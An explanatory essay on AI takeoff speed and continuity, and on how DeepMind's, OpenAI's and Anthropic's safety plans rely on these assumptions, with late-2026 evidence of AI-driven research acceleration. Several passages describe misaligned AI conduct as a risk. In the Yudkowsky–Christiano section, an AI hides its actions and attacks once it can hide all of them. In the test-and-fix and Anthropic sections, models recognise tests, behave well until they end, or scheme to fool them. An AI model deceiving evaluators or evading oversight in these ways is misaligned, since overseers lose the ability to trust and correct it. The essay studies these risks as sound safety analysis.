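# Which alignment proposals survive a change in their assumed takeoff scenario

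## What is an AI takeoff, and how could alignment depend on it?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them and to avoid unintended harm. It becomes harder as the systems become more capable than the people who check them.

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do most AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No takeoff has yet finished, so every plan for keeping AI aligned during one depends on assumptions about how it will go. For example, a company that plans to test each new model and fix its faults assumes it will have time to do so before the next model arrives.

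*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the dispute over these assumptions, goes back to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years.

### Three ways to measure a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, based on the clock time between a machine of roughly human level and one with "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 catalogue of competing definitions, summarizes Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes,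 hours or days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains the ratio behind these categories. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, that effort increases as the AI becomes more intelligent.

The 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines takeoff speed by a different quantity, world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of slightly under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff therefore includes some years of growth between today's rate and 100%. Christiano expected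 a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI should come first and should already be enough to transform the world.

Oddly, a "slow" takeoff in this sense brings large effects sooner, because weaker AI is already causing upheaval before superintelligence exists. The vocabulary has long annoyed people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes it for this reason and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

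Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both of Bostrom's end points hard to pin down and measures takeoff by progress in physical technology instead. The baseline is the average pace at which human scientists and engineers improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past twenty years. Cotra supposes that AI takes over all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, they would make in each calendar year afterwards. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback also has to pass through factories and chip plants, so the change takes years and shows in the physical world earlier. Cotra suspects that many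 sceptics expect the pace to rise only modestly, which amounts to no takeoff at all.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same events. Suppose a laboratory's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in ten months, inside the laboratory's own data centres, while regulators keep it out of factories and hospitals. Under Bostrom's definition, the takeoff took ten months. World output has grown at its usual rate, and the hard technologies have made about a year's progress in a year, so takeoff has not started on the other two measures. Even two measures of capability can cover different periods. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses a period that begins when AI could easily take over a fifth of all cognitive work and ends when it could take over the rest. That period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins.

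Something close to Bostrom's measure matters most for alignment, because a misaligned system's capabilities make it dangerous whether or not anyone has deployed it. Christiano's and Cotra's measures are more relevant to whether the outside world will notice in time.

### Timeline, speed and continuity

Three further ideas get mixed up in almost every discussion of the subject. A timeline is how long it will be until takeoff begins. Speed is how long takeoff lasts once it has begun. The two can come apart completely, and Cotra suspects that many people who are unworried about AI now combine a very short timeline with a very long wait before AI transforms the world. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* even argues for trading one against the other, on the ground that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence,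 roughly AI that matches people across the range of mental work.)

The third idea is continuity, which people most often confuse with speed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines progress as continuous if general capability rises fairly smoothly and predictably with inputs (computing power, data and research effort), without large jumps. The definition deliberately leaves out calendar time, so if the inputs start to grow faster, capability can rise sharply within months and still be continuous.

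*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) uses GANs, a type of image generator, as a precedent for continuous takeoff. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 their pictures were nearly photorealistic. Each paper improved a little on the last and used more computing power, and no single project leapt ahead.

The same point holds in the extreme case of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes better AI. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. In a growth model that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes from economics, the efficiency of the software, A, then improves at the rate

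dA/dt = k · A^γ

where k depends mainly on the stock of computers. The exponent γ is higher when extra researchers add a lot, and lower when new ideas become harder to find. Whenever γ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Take γ = 2, the generous case in which ideas never get harder to find and twice the researchers do twice the work. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third three, and the whole endless series fits into two years. Yet every doubling consumes the same amount of research labour. Measured against effort, progress is perfectly steady; measured against the calendar, it goes vertical. The model is crude (it ignores the experiments that researchers have to run, and any ceiling on how good software can get), but it is enough to show that "fast" does not imply "discontinuous".

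A discontinuous takeoff isn't necessarily fast. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that a takeoff could progress slowly for years and still contain a surprising breakthrough.

### The exchange of 2021

The argument over continuity took its present shape on 14 September 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and the two then argued for some hours in an online chat. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano argues that earlier systems could do nearly as well whatever a world-ending system can do. If one AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, another could have done it in a month, years before. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but denies that their effects will be proportionate. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10%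 of the human impact on the world. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage and so will find the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky still takes the human case as proof that small changes in design can produce very broad abilities. The two found hardly any bets on which their predictions differed, partly because Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep even impressive AI out of the economy until the end.

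Yudkowsky conceded that some curve is always smooth, which moved the dispute to whether the curves that matter are smooth, namely those from technology to ability and from ability to effects. One of his examples is especially troubling for alignment because it needs no jump in ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that can hide all of it has reason to attack. A small, continuous gain in skill would then produce an abrupt change in behaviour, and tests on the earlier system would have been falsely reassuring. Continuity in inputs makes such surprises less likely but does not rule them out.

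### Three reference scenarios

Separately varying the speed of takeoff and the presence of jumps in capability helps show how much a proposal depends on each. A model generation is a newly trained frontier model that replaces the last as the most capable, and step size is the difference in capability between one generation and the next. The three scenarios below have the same total gain in capability.

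| Scenario | Model generations | Time per generation | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Ten, of ordinary step size | About six months | Five years |
| Fast continuous | The same ten steps | About five weeks | One year |
| Discontinuous | One covers most of the distance | Left open | Left open |

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and a real takeoff could mix the three cases, for example by starting at the slow pace and finishing at the fast one, as in the growth model above. Both continuous cases would count as "moderate" in Bostrom's bands. The three cases support the kind of planning that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends to government planners, which is to use forecasts to structure scenarios and prepare for several of them instead of optimising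 around one estimate.

### What a proposal can depend on

The scenarios differ in ways that touch alignment proposals at five points.

Some proposals need correction rounds. A correction round is one cycle of finding a fault in a model, diagnosing it, fixing it and testing the fix. What counts is how many rounds fit in before the critical point, the first time an AI system could take control if misaligned, so that nobody could undo the failure. (Whether such a point leaves developers only one try, even in a slow takeoff, is a dispute of its own.)

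Other proposals depend on how much capability increases from one AI to the next. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that in a continuous takeoff, each AI would be only slightly better than the one before. The AIs that monitor a new model would then be nearly as capable as it is, but after a large jump they would not be. The time between steps doesn't matter for these proposals, so ten small steps in one year would work as well as ten in five years.

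Parliaments, courts and inspectors do not work faster when AI progress speeds up. A new law that takes two years to pass can arrive midway through the slow takeoff, but a year after the fast one ends.

Takeoff speed also affects whether there are warning shots, which are AI failures serious enough to change how people act and small enough to survive. These can happen only while models are capable enough to do alarming things but too weak to do irreversible ones. The slow scenario has room for such a period. The fast continuous scenario includes the same models, but people have only weeks to react to them. A jump in capabilities may skip the period altogether.

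Last, a proposal may assume that later models will be the same kind as those it was designed for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Neither the speed of a takeoff nor the size of its steps determines whether this assumption holds. However, a new kind of system is one of the more likely causes of a jump in capabilities, and AI researchers working very fast could change the basic method more than once in a year.

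The five are not independent. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) gives an earlier list of assumptions that scientists rely on without noticing and that alignment may not permit, such as being able to fail safely and try again. Shimi observed that when one assumption fails, others tend to fail with it. For example, if nobody can bound how powerful a system will be, nobody can bound the damage from a failed first attempt. Likewise, a single large step can remove the rounds of correction, the survivable failures and the similarity between successive models all at once.

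A proposal survives a change of scenario if it keeps most of its value without a redesign, though it may require more resources or become less reliable. It does not survive if it works only after someone replaces its central mechanism, though the replacement may still be useful.

### An everyday proposal in the three scenarios

The most ordinary alignment proposal is to test a model, fix it, and then release it. In this hypothetical example, each round of correction takes a human team two months.

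In the slow takeoff, three rounds fit into each generation and thirty into the whole takeoff. The team can try a fix, find that it only hid the fault, and try again before the next model replaces the current one. Some faults will still get through, but as long as the models remain short of the critical point, the result is more like a bad product launch than a catastrophe. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* compares it to the release of Windows Vista. The proposal works about as well as it does now, which depends on the quality of the tests.

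In the fast continuous takeoff, a two-month round takes longer than a five-week generation. The fix for the third model is ready when the fourth is almost due for replacement, and the team completes six rounds in a year that brings ten models. A fix may carry over to the next model because the steps are small, but the team is always working on a system that is no longer the most capable. The proposal, as human teams run it today, does not survive. To restore three rounds per generation, the team would have to cut each round to about twelve days, which probably means handing most of the diagnosis and testing to AI. The redesigned proposal would also depend on whether the AI doing the repairs is itself trustworthy.

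Today, developers patch a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to break its rules, in the next version. CeSIA warns that in a fast takeoff they might have to fix every such vulnerability before deployment, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely. In the fast continuous scenario, this conclusion holds only if repairs still happen at a human pace while everything else accelerates.

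Doing the rounds of repair five times faster rescues the proposal in the previous scenario but does almost nothing for it in the discontinuous takeoff. The team can run as many rounds as it likes before the jump, but those rounds teach it about the old model. The first round on the new model can begin only when that model exists, and by then it may already be past the critical point. The team can still test the new model in confinement before release, but the tests come from experience with far weaker systems, and a misaligned model of that ability could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

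## What do the leading laboratories' safety plans assume about takeoff?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all plan to keep advanced AI safe through some version of the test-and-fix cycle, which works only if each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. The companies differ in how openly they state that assumption and in how much calendar time their plans also need. All three also use safeguards, such as monitoring and access limits, to reduce the harm a misaligned model could do.

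### Planning only a few steps ahead

DeepMind states its assumptions more fully than the other leading laboratories. Its April 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out five beliefs about how AI will develop, each of which justifies part of the approach.

DeepMind sees no reason for progress to stop at the level of the most capable humans. If AI passes that level, people alone will be unable to judge everything a model does, so the plan uses AI systems to help. DeepMind is unsure when very capable AI will arrive but finds 2030 plausible, so it concentrates on "anytime" measures, which engineers could quickly add to today's training methods. The plan leaves out slower research, such as the mathematical theory of agents, though DeepMind considers it worth funding.

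DeepMind also considers an intelligence explosion plausible. That would leave very little time to react, so DeepMind expects AI to take on more of the safety work. It assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, by scaling up learning and search. If that approach stops producing progress, the dangers will mostly stop growing too, so only a new paradigm would undermine the plan.

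The plan relies most on the remaining belief, approximate continuity in inputs. This belief lets researchers test their methods and discover mistakes while models are still improving. It also lets DeepMind prepare for the abilities that might plausibly appear over "the next several scales" and leave anything stronger for later, so its methods don't need to work on an arbitrarily capable AI.

DeepMind's safety plan is aimed at AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It explicitly defers work on superintelligence, AI that edits its own weights, and AI whose goals drift as it forms new concepts while reasoning. The plan therefore covers roughly the beginning of a takeoff.

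DeepMind expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research through "bootstrapping", in which each aligned generation helps to align the next. This requires models that do the research as well as they can, because novel research is hard for anyone else to check.

Deferring problems is reasonable in the slow takeoff because researchers have months per generation to see what is coming and prepare for it. DeepMind's continuity assumption still holds in the fast continuous takeoff, but researchers have to do the postponed work about five times faster. DeepMind thinks AI will speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates for now, since both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. It concedes that the longer-term balance is hard to predict. If capabilities research became five times faster and safety research only twice as fast, safety researchers would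 do 40% as much work per generation as before.

DeepMind's safety plan excludes a discontinuous takeoff. If AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, DeepMind considers it very likely that it would have failed to foresee some major problem. Without continuity, the plan's justification for postponing work on some problems would fail first. Its methods for supervising and training models might still have some value, but nobody would have designed or tested them for the new system.

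### Which jumps DeepMind can tolerate

Approximate continuity leaves room for some surprises. DeepMind accepts sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

A jump in capability is too large if a model goes from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Severe harm usually takes a complex plan, and a model that succeeds only occasionally will probably fail at some step. Jumps must also be infrequent, because a company can mount an emergency effort after an occasional surprise but can't do so constantly. The limit on generality assumes that a model's weaker skills will restrict what it can do with a stronger one. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be too poor at long-term planning to do much with them.

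A footnote adds that "sufficiently drastic acceleration" would count as a jump, because it would have similar consequences. Here too, DeepMind measures progress against inputs rather than calendar time. The assumption would fail if the same amount of computing power and research effort suddenly produced far more capability, but not if a million automated researchers made ten years of progress in one year, because research effort would have risen too.

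DeepMind argues that, given enough help from AI, a burst of progress would look closer to trend if plotted against the amount of thinking that goes into preparing for it. This makes the assumption of smooth progress easier to satisfy than it first appears, but also less comforting, because smooth progress doesn't ensure that the preparation happens. In the fast continuous takeoff, a five-week generation contains as much capabilities research as a six-month one did. It contains as much safety research only if the laboratory assigns enough computers and AI researchers to safety and those researchers are trustworthy.

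Abilities can also jump without a new model. DeepMind notes that someone outside a laboratory might find a better way to prompt or equip a model already on sale. Users everywhere would then have access to abilities that the laboratory never tested for safety. This could happen even in a slow takeoff, so a laboratory needs some margin between the abilities its tests show and those its safeguards can handle. The margin has to be wider when improvements are less predictable, and DeepMind accepts that at some point it would become impractical.

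### How deployment became a safety method

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees development as continuous, with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

Expecting gradual progress instead of a sudden leap reverses the case for releasing a model. If a laboratory has a fairly harmless model and expects the next one to be a huge leap, users' experience with the current model will reveal little about its successor, so the most the laboratory can do is practise being careful. OpenAI gives this as its reason for treating GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, with more caution than its abilities seemed to deserve. If the laboratory expects the next model to be only somewhat better, deployment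 "aids rather than opposes safety", in OpenAI's phrase. The faults and misuses that users find are likely to turn up again, and a release exposes them while they are still easy to fix. It also gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI, however, describes lessons from earlier models and training methods as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had made instead of the AI itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Such restrictions are sensible, but they mean that fewer people use the model and find its faults. Learning from deployment therefore gets harder as models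 become more dangerous, even in a slow takeoff.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published by the institute, objects that continuous progress need not be slow, and that being able to predict a disaster doesn't make it safe. It suggests that OpenAI may be using "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", which would conflict with OpenAI's expectation that AI will change the world more than the centuries since the 1500s have.

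The inconsistency MIRI alleges in OpenAI's position is less clear than MIRI's reply suggests. OpenAI expects the transformation to start within a few years and eventually be enormous, but doesn't say how long it will take. Its statement is compatible with a takeoff lasting either a year or decades. MIRI therefore has a stronger case that OpenAI is vague about pace than that it is inconsistent. The length of the takeoff also determines how much a company can learn between releases.

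MIRI's author has another objection, which would apply at any takeoff speed. OpenAI hopes to use more intelligent AI to align superintelligence, and admits that nobody has yet proved this possible. The author answers that nobody knows whether AI will become able to solve alignment before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe, and that OpenAI should have to show its plan is safe before proceeding. The author also cites OpenAI's warning that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. AI could reach that point through a series of small steps without any single step looking unusual.

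Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of GPT-2 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He was at OpenAI for the launch and denied that any of the caution came from expecting a discontinuity. The company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered iterative deployment already. He feared that the new account would lead people to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding a model back.

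If Brundage is right, believing in continuity doesn't determine how boldly a company should release its models. A company also learns about its model from a staged release, which does less damage if the model turns out to be worse than expected. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be that small.

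The fast continuous takeoff looks ideal by Trager's criterion, with ten small steps in a year, but some lessons take longer to learn than others. Users can find a jailbreak within days, but it may take years to see how a model affects employment or people's trust in what they read. OpenAI's approach would first fail to give society enough time to adapt, while the search for technical faults could continue for longer. In the discontinuous takeoff, the argument for learning by deployment fails by OpenAI's own reasoning, and its former caution would be the better policy. OpenAI does not say what observation would make it return to that policy.

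### Reassurance from the previous model

Anthropic's early plan, the 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, hedged against a different uncertainty, how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and warn others.

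None of these scenarios specifies how fast takeoff will be, but speed matters more in some than in others. If alignment is easy, even a one-year takeoff might go well. The intermediate scenario needs time for research, and an alarm is useful only if governments and other companies can still act on it. Anthropic also has to find out which scenario it is in by studying increasingly capable models. In a discontinuous takeoff, this would fail first, because the decisive evidence might come only from the model whose capabilities jump.

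Anthropic's later documents rely on continuity more directly. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had not established the sixfold safety margin in scale that its policy called for. It considered rough predictions good enough for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the same idea to alignment. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. Part of the case rests on the preceding model, Opus 4.5, which customers and staff had used very widely, including for high-stakes work. Many researchers had also looked for signs of misalignment in it. Consistent dangerous goals would probably have left some trace, and nobody had found one. Opus 4.6 was similar in training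 and ability, so a dramatic change in its goals was unlikely.

Opus 4.5, the earlier model, had also been poor at scheming subtly when testers tried to make it do so, which suggests that a slightly better model could not fool every test. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and older models to run and score some of the tests on Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5's record in real use gave the company further reason to trust the scores. Anthropic combines this evidence with direct tests of Opus 4.6 and does not consider any one piece sufficient.

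Anthropic says this is "not a fully general form of argument" that could show all its future models to be safe. The argument needs a predecessor that is not dramatically less capable and has been used long enough for problems to appear. A fast continuous takeoff would meet the first requirement, but five weeks of use gives much weaker evidence than six months. A discontinuous takeoff would leave no similar predecessor, so this argument would be the first part of the safety case to fail. Even in a slow takeoff, a misaligned model might behave well for many months while waiting for a better chance to misbehave. Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to do this without earlier failures revealing the danger.

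Anthropic's recent models have already made this argument harder to support. In April 2026 the company described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as significantly more capable than any before it, which makes experience with earlier models less informative. By August it had an internal system, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, but Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Small steps provide limited reassurance if the company cannot measure them, and a model that stays inside the company never gets the wide public use that supported the argument for Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty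 after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Rules that run on the calendar

Anthropic's safety policy once contained a provision that could have worked at almost any speed of continuous takeoff, because it tied the pace of development to the pace of safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

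Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause development in February 2026. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company says it will not follow those recommendations alone, because the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

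One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined increase is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If the slow takeoff's pace is the baseline, the fast continuous takeoff is five times faster and well over the threshold. In a discontinuous takeoff, the first clear sign of acceleration could be the dangerous model itself.

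The reporting schedule is less adaptable. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so every generation in the slow takeoff gets at least one. In the fast continuous takeoff, two to five generations would pass between reports. The policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model the company has publicly analysed. Those 30 days are most of a five-week generation, and outside reviewers, where the policy calls for them, get another 30 days to comment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz already considers a one-month lag long.

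Timely outside scrutiny is therefore the first part of the policy to fail when takeoff speeds up. Anthropic could fix this in the fast continuous takeoff by reporting more often, probably with AI doing much of the analysis. After a large jump, an analysis published within 30 days might be too late, because the company's staff and systems could already be using the model. Anthropic would have to complete the analysis before anyone used the model.

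| Laboratory | Assumption | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stated: progress will not stop at human level | Using AI to help supervise AI |
| Google DeepMind | Stated: timelines are uncertain, and very capable AI by 2030 is plausible | Preferring measures that fit today's training methods |
| Google DeepMind | Stated: AI research may accelerate sharply | Handing more safety work to AI |
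| Google DeepMind | Stated: capability rises smoothly with inputs | Testing methods as models improve, and deferring superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | Stated: the current way of building AI will continue | Most of the specific methods in the plan |
| OpenAI | Stated: AGI is one point in a series of systems | Releasing models in order to learn how to make the next ones safe |
| Anthropic | Stated: a new model closely resembles a widely used predecessor | Part of the case that the new model has no dangerous goals |
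| Anthropic | Implied by its schedule: risks change little within a few months | Outside scrutiny while the model in question is still current |

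## How fast and how smooth does takeoff look in late 2026?

By late 2026, AI progress at one leading company was probably about twice as fast as before, and AI itself was probably a large part of the reason. A five-year takeoff therefore looks less likely than it did a year earlier. Whether takeoff would be smooth has to be judged separately.

### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of the acceleration is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed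 about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

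The uncertainty is wider than that interval. METR's other analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The other companies may also have accelerated less. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up by a different amount.

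Readers also have to take some of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's private view was similar to METR's. In August the company told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had already passed two. This agreement only modestly supports METR's figure, since both organisations were looking at much the same data.

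### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The share matters because acceleration caused by AI can lead to further acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different possibility, the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI helps researchers produce ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

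(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both increase fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted. This would make runaway acceleration less likely, because a company can copy AI researchers immediately but has to wait for chips and electricity.

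*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so to double the overall pace through algorithms alone, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the answer to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

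Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold per researcher, so a tenfold gain is less implausible than it sounds. Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That lower bound is far below twelvefold. It also assumes that the code is as good as before, and others at METR disagree with it. The existence of a gain per researcher is therefore much more certain than its size.

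An acceleration also might not continue. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on the Epoch index had already become about twice as fast in early 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research. The pace then stayed steady enough for METR to use it as the baseline for its own estimate. The latest doubling in speed could be another move to a higher but steady rate.

### What forecasters concluded

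In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy of doubled progress due to AI. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

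The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its mind more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group takes METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 at under 4%.

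All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

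The group's methods give a wide range of dates for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating from staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's old model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The second method deserves some suspicion, since the model's forecast had just proved badly wrong and the group reached no firm conclusion about why.

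Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the case for a slow takeoff, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, a November interview; Patel, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can shift the predicted date a long way.

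The AI Futures Project calls the METR report the biggest single influence on its update, so these forecasts don't independently confirm METR's result. Most of them are also about timelines, and are weaker evidence of how long a takeoff would last. The best clue to duration is the gap between the AI Futures Project's two milestones. The group thinks a superhuman researcher is likely in 2027 and gives roughly even odds that AI that beats top experts at nearly everything will arrive by the end of that year, so it must consider a gap of less than a year quite plausible. Tom Davidson's 2023 model gave a median of three years for the longer transition from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it.

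### When does faster research become explosive?

The growth model introduced earlier shows what would have to be true for AI research to keep accelerating by itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* begins with an equation for the growth rate of software efficiency, A:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if, for instance, researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

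Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA. Putting this into the first equation gives the earlier model, with its exponent γ written out as 1 + λ − β:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth becomes explosive, with each doubling faster than the last, when γ is above 1, which means that r = λ/β is also above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the AI workforce produces more than enough progress to double it again. If r is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and growth slows.

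DeepMind takes its estimates of r from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues. The best data are for computer chess, where r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, giving a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.12. So r is probably below the threshold of 1 there, but could be above it. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. None of these fields is frontier AI research, which might have quite different returns.

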